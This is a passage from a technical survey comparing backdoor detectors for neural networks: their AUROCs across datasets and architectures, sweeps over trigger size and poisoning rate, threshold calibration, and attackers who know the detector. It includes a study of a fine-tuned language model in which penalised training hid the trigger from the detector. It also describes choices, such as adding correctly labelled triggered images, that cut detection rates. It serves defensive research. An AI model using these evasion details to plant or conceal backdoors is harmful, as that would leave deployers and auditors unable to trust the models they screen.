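Changing the architecture can alter the detectors' ranking as much as changing the dataset. Huang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 tests on MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network; MobileViT, which combines convolutions with a transformer; and Swin, a vision transformer. The table shows their AUROCs averaged over six attacks. It excludes WaNet and BPP because of the probable copying error in the ResNet-18 results.

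| Detector | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | MobileViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPROM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.927 |
| Activation Clustering | 0.985 | 0.596 | 0.829 | 0.500 |
| Confusion Training | 0.952 | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.951 |
| SCAn | 0.930 | 0.960 | 0.594 | 0.860 |
| STRIP | 0.758 | 0.909 | 0.847 | 0.935 |

Confusion Training hardly changes, while Activation Clustering drops to chance on Swin. SCAn does better than Activation Clustering on Swin but much worse on MobileViT. BPROM ranks third on Swin across these six attacks, but adding a seventh, WaNet, puts it first again, with an AUROC of 0.937 to Confusion Training's 0.889.

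BPROM can also detect backdoors in suspect models whose architecture differs from that of its shadow models. With ResNet-18 shadow models and MobileNetV2 suspects, its AUROC was 1.000 against each of three attacks.

In TrojAI's 2021 round, architecture changed detection accuracy by only about half a percentage point. In 2022, one team's detectors were correct for 95% of ResNet-50 networks but 67% of MobileNetV2 networks. Another team's were correct for 83% and 84%, respectively, so MobileNetV2 was not harder for every method.

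### When an average hides the ranking

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) provides a more recent comparison across datasets. Its detector, functional attribution, looks for suspicious inputs by testing whether trusted clean images can account for the network's answer to a new image. The method moves the network's weights in about 2,000 small, partly random steps around their trained values. At each step, it records the network's loss on the trusted images and on the new one, using the network's original prediction as the label.

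If the new image relies on the same features as the trusted images, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. A triggered image relies on the trigger, so its loss should follow a different pattern. The basic score is the average correlation:

s(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ corr[ ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x) ]

where ℓ(zᵢ) and ℓ(x) are the losses on trusted image zᵢ and new image x over the series of steps. Low values are suspicious. One variant averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average. Another does the same with a measure that also penalises differences in the size of the losses.

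Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the defence effectiveness rating (DER) instead of AUROC, so that they can include methods that repair a network:

DER = (ΔASR − ΔAcc + 1) / 2

ΔASR is the fall in attack success rate and ΔAcc is the fall in clean accuracy, with any rise counted as zero. A defence that cuts the ASR by 0.90 and clean accuracy by 0.05 has a DER of 0.925, and one that does nothing has a DER of 0.5. For a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, ΔASR is roughly the TPR and ΔAcc is roughly the FPR, provided the attack almost always succeeds and the classifier is almost always right on clean inputs. DER is then close to (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, which is the AUROC of a detector that outputs only yes or no.

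The table shows some of the results on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks, at a 5% poisoning rate. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes neurons that seem to support a backdoor. Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for a small patch that makes the network assign images to that class, and flags a class if its patch is unusually small.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet | All 25 tests |
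|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.931 | 0.758 | 0.896 | 0.593 | 0.800 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.568 | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.832 | 0.773 |
| STRIP | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Functional attribution, basic | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.890 |
| Functional attribution, by class | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.831 | 0.910 |
| Functional attribution, by class and size | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 |

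Among the existing methods, STRIP has the best overall average but ranks first only on Tiny ImageNet. ANP beats it by 0.15 on CIFAR-10. Of the three functional attribution variants, the one with the best average also ranks first only on Tiny ImageNet. Someone who chose a detector by its overall average would often miss the best one for their dataset.

STRIP's scores rise from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB to Tiny ImageNet, as they did on the five shared attacks in Huang and colleagues' study. This may be because a blended clean picture can have higher entropy when there are more classes, up to 3.3 bits with ten classes and 7.6 bits with 200. Neither team tested this explanation.

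In a paired test over the 25 combinations of dataset and attack, the best variant outperformed STRIP (p = 0.026). This p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers selected the best variant after seeing the results, and the 25 combinations share only four datasets. They also chose each input-level detector's threshold to maximise its DER on the test data. A defender could not choose thresholds this way, and doing so gives these detectors an advantage over repair methods, which have one fixed result.

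The benchmark contained errors. Its leaderboard listed identical values at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 1% for three attacks on Tiny ImageNet. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also excluded BadNets because they could not reproduce its reported success rates.

### Pooling models from different datasets

A study can pool all its models and compute a single AUROC instead of averaging several. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) did this in *CLIP-Inspector* for versions of CLIP that a provider has adapted to a customer's classes by prompt tuning. The provider trains only a small extra network, which adjusts the text that CLIP compares with each image. This network can contain a backdoor while the rest of CLIP stays unchanged.

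Their detector takes 1,000 unrelated pictures and, for each class c, searches for a faint pattern that makes the model assign them to c. The class is suspicious if the pattern works on many pictures and the search reaches a low loss:

S(c) = z_ASR(c) − z_loss(c)

Each z is how many standard deviations the class is from the average class. CLIP-Inspector then standardises S across the classes and uses the highest value as the model's score.

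Jindal and colleagues tested ten datasets, with one clean and four backdoored models for each. The pooled AUROC was 0.973 for CLIP-Inspector, 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse is designed to find a small patch, but most of the attacks altered the whole picture. In the previous comparison, Neural Cleanse had the highest DER among existing defences on CIFAR-100.

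The pooled AUROC compares scores across datasets, such as a backdoored pet classifier's score with a clean aircraft classifier's, so the scores need to be on the same scale. CLIP-Inspector's are not, because it standardises values across the K candidate classes, which limits the score to √(K − 1). That limit is 3 for ten classes and 7 for 50. Most of the models had 50 candidate classes, but those for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, had only ten, so a backdoored EuroSAT model cannot score above 3, however obvious its backdoor.

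With its standard threshold, CLIP-Inspector misclassified three of the 50 models. It missed a backdoored model for EuroSAT and one for textures, and wrongly flagged the clean model for aircraft types. The clean models for these three datasets had the lowest accuracy on classes they weren't trained on, between 32% and 50%, compared with at least 69% for the others. Jindal and colleagues attribute the errors to classes that are hard to separate, which is plausible, but EuroSAT's small number of classes could also explain the error there. Each dataset has only one clean model to compare with four backdoored ones, and four pairs are too few for a useful AUROC per dataset.

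### Models that the developers have not seen

Detectors that learn from example networks, such as BPROM and DFBScanner, can overfit to those examples. TrojAI's organisers therefore divided each round's networks into a public training set, a hidden test set and a hidden holdout set. They included the holdout set to catch teams that tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

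In the February 2021 round, one team made three submissions in a row that did very well on the training networks but poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden sets. Reese and colleagues found no sign that the detectors they examined had overfitted to the test set, since the detectors did not do noticeably worse on the holdout set.

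Many detectors that did well on hidden networks from their own round did badly when the organisers ran them on networks from other image-classification rounds. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 networks and poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors transferred more widely with each round, which suggests that exposure to more kinds of network helped.

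### A procedure for comparing detectors

1. **Use the same models.** Run every detector on the same clean and backdoored networks, and keep some networks hidden until the developers have fixed all their settings. Input-level detectors should also judge the same pictures.
2. **Use the same clean data.** A detector with 2,500 clean images has an advantage over one with 300. If the methods need different amounts, test each at several sizes.
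3. **Change one thing at a time.** When moving to a new dataset, keep the attacks the same and report both the poisoning rate and the share of the target class that is poisoned.
4. **Report each dataset and architecture before any average.** Every average should cover the same attacks. Pool scores only if they have the same scale on every dataset.
5. **Put the worst case beside the mean.** On the five shared attacks in Huang and colleagues' study, Confusion Training has a slightly higher mean over the three datasets than SCAn, 0.922 against 0.916. But its worst dataset average is 0.863, while SCAn's is 0.899. A defender who does not know which dataset their own will resemble may prefer SCAn.
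6. **Give a paired interval for the difference.** Draw a random sample of the tested networks with replacement, compute both detectors' AUROCs on that sample, and record the difference. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Testing two detectors on the same networks makes the estimated difference in AUROC more precise, because an unusual network often affects both detectors. Suppose two model-level detectors have AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85 on the same 30 clean and 30 backdoored networks. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% interval for the difference of about 0.05 ± 0.13 if the two AUROCs vary independently, and about 0.05 ± 0.08 if they have a correlation of 0.6. Even the narrower interval includes zero, so it doesn't show which detector is better.

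## Comparing detectors across trigger sizes, poisoning rates and attack types

An attacker chooses the trigger's size, how many images to poison and which classes to affect, and each choice can change a detector's AUROC. Researchers measure each effect with a sweep, varying one factor and keeping the others fixed.

### Running a sweep

Suppose a team wants to know how trigger size affects a model-level detector on CIFAR-10. It could proceed as follows:

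1. Fix the attack, the poisoning rate, the trigger's position and contrast, and the training settings.
2. Train about 30 backdoored networks for each trigger size, each from a different random start. With one network per size, the team could not tell the effect of size from ordinary variation between training runs.
3. Train 30 clean networks and compare every size with the same 30.
4. Report the ASR and the clean accuracy beside each AUROC.
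5. Add the triggers to pictures and show them to the clean networks as well.

The attack success rate (ASR) is a check on whether the test is valid. If it is close to zero, the "backdoored" networks have no working backdoor, so the AUROC doesn't measure backdoor detection. The last step catches triggers so strong that they make any network misclassify, backdoored or not.

Another design holds the ASR constant instead of the poisoning rate. Wang and colleagues tested DTInspector this way, raising the poisoning rate in steps of 0.1% until the ASR passed 95%. This design shows how hard it is to detect equally effective attacks. But if small triggers need more poison to reach 95%, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the poisoning rate changes too.

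### Detecting backdoors that barely work

Huang and colleagues varied the trigger size for BPROM, which judges a model by how well it adapts to an unrelated task.

| Dataset | Trigger size | Blend ASR | Adaptive-Blend ASR | AUROC, both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4×4 | 0.269 | 0.016 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8×8 | 0.974 | 0.049 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16×16 | 0.994 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| GTSRB | 4×4 | 0.842 | 0.027 | 1.000 |
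| GTSRB | 8×8 | 0.994 | 0.194 | 1.000 |
| GTSRB | 16×16 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

They conclude that BPROM stays reliable as attacks get stronger. More surprisingly, it does equally well when the attack fails. It perfectly separated clean networks from backdoored ones with an ASR of 1.6%, which is barely above the rate expected without a trigger. A clean CIFAR-10 network in their study had an accuracy of 93.7%, so if its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 0.7% of the pictures from other classes to any given class.

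BPROM may have detected the effects of the altered training data. Poisoning gives images wrong labels, and a network that cannot pick out a small, faint trigger has to fit those labels in some other way. This could distort its features and make the network harder to adapt, even if it never learns a backdoor. Alternatively, the networks may have learned a backdoor but respond only to a stronger trigger than the one in the test. The clean and poisoned networks may also have been trained differently in some other way.

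Training control networks on the same number of mislabelled images, but without a trigger, would help to distinguish these explanations. Huang and colleagues do not report such a control. If BPROM also gave these networks high scores, it would be detecting wrong labels. If it scored them like clean networks, the trigger would matter, and the team could look for a dormant backdoor by testing larger and more visible triggers. A buyer might still want to know that someone had altered the training data, but careless labelling could also produce high scores.

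### Poisoning rates that do not fit together

The same study also varied the poisoning rate, with these results on CIFAR-10:

| Poisoning rate | Blend AUROC | Adaptive-Blend AUROC | Blend ASR | Adaptive-Blend ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 0.933 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| 20% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Here, by contrast, the attack almost always works, but BPROM does little better than chance at the lowest poisoning rate. A backdoor with a high attack success rate can therefore still be hard to detect.

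These AUROCs conflict with others in the paper. For BadNets, BPROM's AUROC was 1 at every poisoning rate from 0.2% to 10%, although the attack success rate was only 0.709 at 0.2%. In the main comparison, its AUROC for Blend was 1.000 at a poisoning rate of 0.3% (150 images). At 5% (2,500 images), it was 0.607.

The difference between the attacks could explain the BadNets result, because BPROM learned from example networks with BadNets backdoors. It cannot explain why Blend was easier to detect with less poison. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because an AUROC of 0.607 has a standard error of about 0.07 with 30 clean and 30 backdoored networks.

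The sweep may have used fewer example networks, but that would explain only the Blend result. With only two example networks, BPROM's AUROC was 0.667 for Blend, close to the 0.607 in the sweep, but 0.938 for Adaptive-Blend. The results would be easier to reconcile if the rates of 5% to 20% applied to the example networks, but the paper describes them as the suspects' rates.

For Blend, the suspects' accuracy on the new task fell from 53% to 48% to 40% as the poisoning rate rose, and from 38% to 35% to 32% as the trigger grew. BPROM's AUROC was 1.000 whenever this accuracy was 40% or less, and lower otherwise. Adaptive-Blend follows the same pattern. The networks in the size sweep may therefore have had a higher poisoning rate than those in the 5% and 10% tests, which would also help explain why BPROM could detect backdoors that did not work. The paper does not give the poisoning rate for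 the size sweep, so this is a conjecture, and it does not explain the result for Blend at 0.3%. BPROM's performance at low poisoning rates remains uncertain until someone repeats the tests with every setting stated.

For detectors that screen training images, a lower poisoning rate also reduces precision. When Wang and colleagues applied STRIP to a clean CIFAR-10 training set, it flagged 163 images. With 250 poisoned images in the set, it flagged 160 of them and 65 clean images, for a precision of 71%. With only 50 poisoned images and the same error rates, it would have flagged 32 of them and about 65 clean images, for a precision of 33%.

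### When the trigger is large

Neural Cleanse relies on the target class needing an unusually small patch. A larger trigger weakens this signal because the target's patch no longer stands out. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes the same weakness in a later method that also reconstructs the trigger.

DTInspector depends less on trigger size because it compares how a patch affects confident and unconfident images. According to *Confidence Matters* (2022), an earlier version of the DTInspector paper, Neural Cleanse failed once the trigger reached 13×13 pixels, while DTInspector still worked at 22×22. On a 32×32 picture, those triggers would cover 17% and 47% of the area. Size still has some effect on DTInspector because its search penalises large patches.

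Trigger size can also cause problems for detectors that learn from example networks. Wang and colleagues tested two such detectors, ULP and MNTD, on a randomly coloured 8×8 square and a red 12×12 square that were not among the training examples. Both detectors missed both backdoors, but DTInspector found them. The test covers only two triggers, which differed from the examples in more than size.

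A trigger can also be too large to count as a backdoor. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, present a detector that searches for a working trigger using only queries. It starts with a random trigger and changes it repeatedly, usually keeping changes that help but sometimes accepting a worse trigger so that the search does not get stuck. A small improvement in a trigger may not change any prediction, so the search uses a smoothed version of the ASR:

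cASR = (1/b) · Σₓ 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(x)))

Here b is the number of clean pictures in the test, δ(x) is the target class's lead over the highest-scoring other class when picture x carries the trigger, and λ controls the smoothing. As λ grows, each term approaches 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the average approaches the ASR. The detection score is the highest cASR that the search finds.

DeBackdoor had an AUROC of 1.0 for patch triggers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, but 0.9 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The MNIST triggers were as large as 10×10 pixels on 28×28 pictures, big enough to redraw a digit. At that size, DeBackdoor's search could find patches that fooled clean networks almost every time, mostly in the centre of the picture. When it identified the wrong target class, the class was always 8, which is easy to make from other digits. No detector based on whether a trigger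 exists can separate clean networks from backdoored ones well in this case, because clean networks have triggers too.

### One source class, or all of them

A one-to-one trigger only has to make the network classify pictures from one source class as the target class, whereas an all-to-one trigger has to work on pictures from every class. Popovic and colleagues report TPRs for both attacks on four datasets with three kinds of trigger. The table shows the average over the 12 combinations of dataset and trigger, each at an FPR of 5% or less.

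| Detector | All-to-one, average TPR | One-to-one, average TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 66% | 11% |
| STRIP | 48% | 4% |
| ANP | 81% | 40% |
| FreeEagle | 91% | 76% |
| DeBackdoor | 98% | 94% |

Neural Cleanse and STRIP lose most of their detections because both rely on the trigger working on almost any picture. FreeEagle loses fewer because it checks pairs of source and target classes. DeBackdoor has an advantage in this comparison because its search covers the same kinds of trigger as the attacks use. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which may miss an attack that its database does not cover.

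All-to-all attacks leave a detector no ordinary classes to compare with. BPROM also has difficulty detecting them, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the attacker has more control over how these attacks distort the network's features.

DeBackdoor searches with pictures from one source class at a time and takes the highest cASR over all pairs of source and target classes, instead of comparing classes. Its AUROC was 1.00 on three datasets for all-to-all versions of WaNet and of LIRA, an attack that generates faint noise for each picture. CIFAR-10 has 90 source-target pairs and GTSRB has 1,806. The WaNet search took about 15 seconds per class on GTSRB, so if each pair takes as long, checking one network would take more than seven hours.

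For all-to-all LIRA on GTSRB, the average cASR was only 59% for backdoored networks, compared with 10% for clean ones. The 95% threshold that Popovic and colleagues used for WaNet would miss more than a third of those backdoored networks.

### When a clean class hides the target

A backdoor may give its target class a high score and still escape detection because a clean class scores even higher. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) propose a remedy called CSO in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. Miller and Kesidis also worked on MM-BD, which looks for a class with an unusually large margin.

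A clean class gets its score only from its ordinary features, such as a zebra's stripes, while the target class also gets some of its score from the trigger. CSO suppresses each class's ordinary features during the search, so that only the trigger's contribution should remain.

Consider a linear model with three features: stripes, wings and the trigger. The clean class "zebra" has the weights (6, 0, 0), and the target class "bird" has (0, 4, 3). Over all inputs of length 1, the highest possible logit is the length of the weight vector, which is 6 for zebra and 5 for bird. Zebra looks more suspicious. CSO adds a condition:

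l_k = max w_k·y, with ‖y‖ = 1 and y·yᵢ = 0 for every clean example yᵢ of class k

The input y can no longer contain anything that resembles the class's own examples. The highest logit is 0 for zebra without stripes and 3 for bird without wings, so bird stands out as the target.

The general proof assumes that a clean class's weights are a sum of that class's own training images. Ordinary training also pushes the weights away from images of other classes, so real clean scores would not fall exactly to zero. In practice, CSO uses a penalty instead of a strict condition. It takes ten clean images per class and learns which features in the last convolutional layer the network needs to recognise that class. It then penalises the search for producing features similar to these.

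Yang, Miller and Kesidis made the test difficult by using roughly the lowest poisoning rate that gave an ASR of about 90%. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10. For backdoored networks, detection accuracy is the share of trials in which the detector flagged the network and named the correct target class. For clean networks, it is the share that passed. The input-aware attack creates a different trigger for each picture, and BPP reduces the number of colours in the picture.

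| Attack | Type | Poisoning rate | ASR | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean network | 0% | – | 86% | 96% |
| BadNets | All-to-one | 0.1% | 99.9% | 82% | 92% |
| WaNet | All-to-one | 5% | 84.5% | 90% | 88% |
| Input-aware | All-to-one | 5% | 91.7% | 76% | 84% |
| BPP | All-to-one | 1% | 99.6% | 0% | 36% |
| Label-consistent | All-to-one | 5% | 88.5% | 30% | 76% |
| BadNets | One-to-one | 0.1% | 92.2% | 66% | 96% |
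| WaNet | One-to-one | 5% | 91.0% | 0% | 20% |
| Input-aware | One-to-one | 3% | 87.0% | 10% | 48% |
| BPP | One-to-one | 1% | 100% | 0% | 36% |

CSO helps in nearly every row and reduces false alarms, but it does not make the harder attacks easy to detect. Each percentage covers 50 trials, five on each of ten networks, so a single network could account for a ten-point gap.

In the WaNet rows, MM-BD's detection accuracy falls from 90% to 0% when the attack is one-to-one. The trigger type and poisoning rate are the same in both rows, and the one-to-one attack has the higher ASR. A study that reported only "WaNet" would omit the choice of classes, which matters most in this test.

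The poisoning rate also has a large effect. Raising it to 10% increased MM-BD's accuracy against all-to-one BPP from 0% to 66%, and CSO's from 36% to 88%. As in BPROM's sweep, more poison made the backdoor easier to detect even though the ASR could hardly rise further, because it was already 99.6% at 1% poisoning. UNICORN and BTI-DBF had detection rates of 95% and 100% in earlier BadNets tests at 5% poisoning, but 54% and 72% here at 0.1%. BTI-DBF also flagged every clean network in this test, so its 72% is not evidence that it can detect backdoors.

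CSO needs clean images, whereas one of MM-BD's advantages is that it needs none. With five images per class instead of ten, 92% of clean networks passed, and with one, only 70% did.

### Triggers with correct labels

Clean-label attacks, which keep correct labels, vary widely in how hard they are to detect. MM-BD caught every network with a SIG backdoor, whose trigger is a faint wave pattern. It caught only 76% of those with Refool, which imitates reflections, and 16% of those with Narcissus, which optimises its trigger to resemble the target class's features. CSO raised the last two rates to 94% and 56%. BPROM's AUROC appears to be 0.83 for SIG and 0.78 for the label-consistent attack, although Huang and colleagues present these results less clearly than their others. SIG is therefore easy for MM-BD to detect but only moderately easy for BPROM, and an average over clean-label attacks depends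 on which ones a study includes.

Adding correctly labeled images that contain the trigger can also make an attack with wrong labels harder to detect. In a one-to-one BadNets attack, the trigger often works on images from classes the attacker did not choose, which is called collateral damage. Yang, Miller and Kesidis reduced it by adding the trigger to some images from those classes without changing their labels, which teaches the network to ignore the trigger in those classes.

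They then ran a sweep. The share of mislabelled images stayed at 0.1% of the training set, or 50 images, while the share of triggered images with correct labels increased:

| Triggered images with correct labels | ASR | Collateral damage | Detection accuracy, MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 54.3% | 96% |
| 0.05% | 93.6% | 29.3% | 76% |
| 0.10% | 92.1% | 24.6% | 70% |
| 0.20% | 87.1% | 12.5% | 62% |
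| 0.30% | 88.9% | 11.8% | 46% |

This sweep is easier to interpret than BPROM's because only one factor changes. The attack also works well at every setting, so failed backdoors cannot explain the fall in detection. With 150 extra images, the attacker cut detection accuracy by half. The comparison would be stronger with more than ten networks per setting.

### A varied pool of models

Varying one factor at a time shows that factor's effect, but a defender also needs to know how a detector performs when all the factors vary together. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a pool of models to test this in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. Object detection models find and label the objects in a picture, and the backdoors in the study made them mislabel objects, miss them or report objects that were not there.

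For each backdoored model, the researchers chose the trigger's pattern, size and position and the poisoning rate at random. They kept the model only if its average precision was above 0.6 on clean pictures and below 0.05 on triggered ones. They also trained the clean models with random learning rates, batch sizes and seeds, because a detector could otherwise succeed by recognising one standard clean training recipe. For each combination of two datasets and two architectures, the pool had 18 clean models and 18 models for each of the three attacks, or 288 models in all.

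The detector DistScan counts how often each class appears in a model's raw predictions on clean pictures and compares the result with the class frequencies in the training data. Its AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 over the 12 settings. MIA, an earlier method that looks for disagreement between two parts of the model, had an AUROC of 0.91 in one setting and 0.00 in two others, where it ranked every backdoored model below every clean one. In 18 further settings with more attacks and architectures, DistScan averaged 0.87, compared with 0.97 in the first 12.

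With 18 models of each kind, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.05, and there are too few models to calculate a separate AUROC for each trigger size. Researchers could instead record every model's settings and estimate how each setting affects the detection score, as the TrojAI analysis did. They would need to allow for the filter that removes failed attacks. If small triggers succeed only at high poisoning rates, the small-trigger models that remain will tend to have high rates, and small triggers may look easier to detect than they are. Keeping the failed attacks as a separate group would help measure this bias and show whether the detector flags models whose backdoors do not work.

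## Choosing a threshold and testing against an informed attacker

AUROC compares detectors without a threshold, but someone who has to accept or reject a model needs one. Defenders rarely have examples of the attack to tune it with. Clean items are easier to get and are enough to set a threshold that controls the false positive rate (FPR), but the true positive rate (TPR) at that threshold depends on the attack.

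### Percentiles and conformal p-values

STRIP and PSBD both follow the simplest rule, which sets the threshold at the percentile of clean scores that matches the FPR the defender will accept. PSBD uses the 25th percentile, which Li and colleagues treat as roughly the share of clean training images that the defender can tolerate losing.

Percentiles work well with many clean items. With 2,500 clean images, 125 lie beyond a 5% threshold, and the resulting FPR has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. With 19 clean models, only about one lies beyond it. Conformal prediction suits small sets better because it uses only the ranks of the scores. For a suspect with score s and n clean models, the conformal p-value is

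p = (1 + number of clean scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the suspect. If two of 19 clean models score at least as high as the suspect, p is 3/20, or 0.15. If none does, p is 1/20, or 0.05. A clean suspect from the same source as the other 19 is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of ranking first, however the scores are distributed.

With n clean models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a defender who wants an FPR of 1% needs at least 99 of them. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 the defender could have drawn. The FPR for a given set exceeds 10% if all 19 scores fall in the lower 90% of the clean distribution, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. As with MM-BD, the p-value is not the probability that the model is clean, because that probability also depends on how common backdoors are.

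### A detector with a guarantee

A defender often has no clean models for the suspect model's task, so *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) trains shadow models on whatever clean images the defender has and uses those models' scores for calibration.

CBD's score is the local dominant probability (LDP). The detector takes one correctly classified picture from each of the K classes and makes 1,024 copies of each with random noise. It records the share of copies that the network assigns to each class, averages these shares over the K pictures and keeps the largest average:

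LDP = max_k (1/K) · Σⱼ p_k(xⱼ)

where p_k(xⱼ) is the share of noisy copies of picture xⱼ that the network assigns to class k. In a clean four-class network, most copies should stay in their own class, so the LDP is close to 0.25. Suppose that in a backdoored network, 40% of the copies from each of the other three classes move to the target class, while the target's own copies stay there. The LDP is then (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55. The score rises because a small trigger that survives noise creates a region of the target class close to every picture.

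The published p-value leaves out the 1 in the numerator. With 19 clean models, a suspect that ranks first gets a p-value of 0 and one that ranks second gets 0.05. Both are flagged at the 0.05 level, so the expected FPR is 10%. With the 100 shadow models that Xiang and colleagues normally use, the expected FPR is only 5.9%.

CBD guarantees detection of any backdoor that meets the condition

Δ < σ · [ Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s*) ]

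Here Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the K pictures, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and s* is the LDP that sets off the alarm. π measures how well the trigger survives noise. It is the lowest share, across the triggered pictures, of a picture's noisy copies that are classified as the target class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

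For CIFAR-10, σ was 1.14. If s* is 0.4 and π is 0.9, the condition covers every trigger with Δ below 1.75. If π is 0.6, the limit falls to 0.58, and if π is below 0.4, the condition covers no trigger. The triggers that cannot escape detection are therefore small ones that withstand noise.

A defender can't check the condition for a suspect model, because Δ and π describe an unknown trigger. A model that passes CBD may therefore still be backdoored. The guarantee also assumes one trigger and one target class. CBD's limit on false positives assumes that clean suspects tend to score no higher than the shadow models. This held on all four datasets Xiang and colleagues examined, probably because the shadow models had less training data, which tends to raise the LDP.

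The shadow models sometimes have extremely high scores, which make the threshold too strict. CBD can set aside the highest scores, but this weakens the limit on false positives. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 with 100 shadow models. The numbers in parentheses are the shares of attacks that met the condition for guaranteed detection.

| Scores set aside | Average limit on FPR | Clean models flagged | BadNets detected | Chessboard pattern detected | Blend detected |
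|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 0% | 50% (5%) | 100% (90%) | 45% (30%) |
| 10 | 14.9% | 20% | 75% (20%) | 100% (95%) | 55% (35%) |
| 20 | 24.8% | 25% | 75% (25%) | 100% (100%) | 60% (40%) |

On GTSRB and a dataset of house numbers, CBD flagged no clean models at any of these settings. The guarantee covers few BadNets attacks because a visible patch changes the picture too much. But for random patterns with a Δ of at most 0.75, it covered 98% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 40% on Tiny ImageNet.

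CBD does not detect WaNet, whose warping does not survive noise well. Xiang and colleagues argue that this sensitivity to noise also makes WaNet easy to disable. When they classified each input by majority vote over many noisy copies, WaNet's success rate fell quickly, with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

### When the threshold drifts

Percentile and conformal thresholds both assume that clean suspects resemble the clean models used for calibration. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows how an ordinary change in training can break this assumption. Its detector compares a fine-tuned language model's weights with those of a trusted clean fine-tune. For each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the weight difference acts on that item, in standard deviations above the average for pairs of clean models. The model's score is the highest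 value in the early layers, and the threshold is the highest score among clean models held out to set it.

The detector had raised no false alarms, but every clean model in that test came from the same training recipe. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate then scored above the threshold, at 1.06 and 1.05 times its value. A low learning rate changes the weights less, so subtracting the trusted fine-tune leaves mostly the trusted model's own changes with the sign reversed, which doesn't happen with pairs of normally trained clean models. The author gives this explanation for layers that an attacker leaves untrained, and it probably applies here too.

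The author recommends rescaling the weight changes before comparing the models. If D is the change that fine-tuning made to one part of the network, the normalised change is

D′ = D · M / ‖D‖

where ‖D‖ is the size of the change and M is the median size of the same change among clean models. A model that has moved a short distance and one that has moved a long distance then differ only in direction. With this correction, the detector flagged none of six clean models, compared with two of six before, and still caught every backdoored model in the test. However, zero false alarms among six models is compatible with a true FPR of up to 46%.

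The author also tried to calibrate by dividing the values in each part of the network by the highest value that a clean model produced there. This reduced the number of triggers recovered from ordinary backdoored models from eight out of eight to three. The clean values were highest in the same layers that carried the trigger's signal, so dividing by them removed that signal too.

The threshold is also unreliable when it is set from very few clean models. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the study had only one. Another clean model from the same source would have a 50% chance of scoring higher than that one.

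### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows how the score is computed can try to keep a backdoored model's score on the clean side of the threshold. Detectors that use only the last layer fail badly against such an attacker, as DFBScanner and HTell did when the attacker left that layer unchanged.

Li and colleagues tested PSBD on backdoored networks trained with an added penalty that lowered the PSU of every image, so that clean images would look as stable under dropout as poisoned ones. They used BadNets and WaNet on CIFAR-10, with three penalty strengths. PSBD's TPR stayed between 0.967 and 1.000, and its FPR was between 0.114 and 0.157. The penalty did change the networks, but PSBD chooses a dropout rate for each network, and the chosen rate moved from 0.7 to 0.8.

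This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the training applied the penalty only once every 50 steps, and a stronger version might have worked. The test also gives the attacker control over training, whereas PSBD is for defenders who train the network themselves on suspect data. A realistic informed attacker would choose different poisoned images instead. In the re-test by Yang, Huang and colleagues, the three correct-label attacks mostly evaded PSBD without any penalty on PSU.

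The language-model study had the opposite result. Its method can also name a word from the trigger, and did so for both models chosen for this test. When the attacker penalised the method's statistic during training, the method named neither trigger at any of the four penalty strengths. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on clean questions did not change. In all eight penalised models, a trigger word still ranked first in some part of the network, but other words had higher values elsewhere. Reporting the top-ranked word from each part would have found the trigger, though the study did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

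### BARBIE's relative competition score

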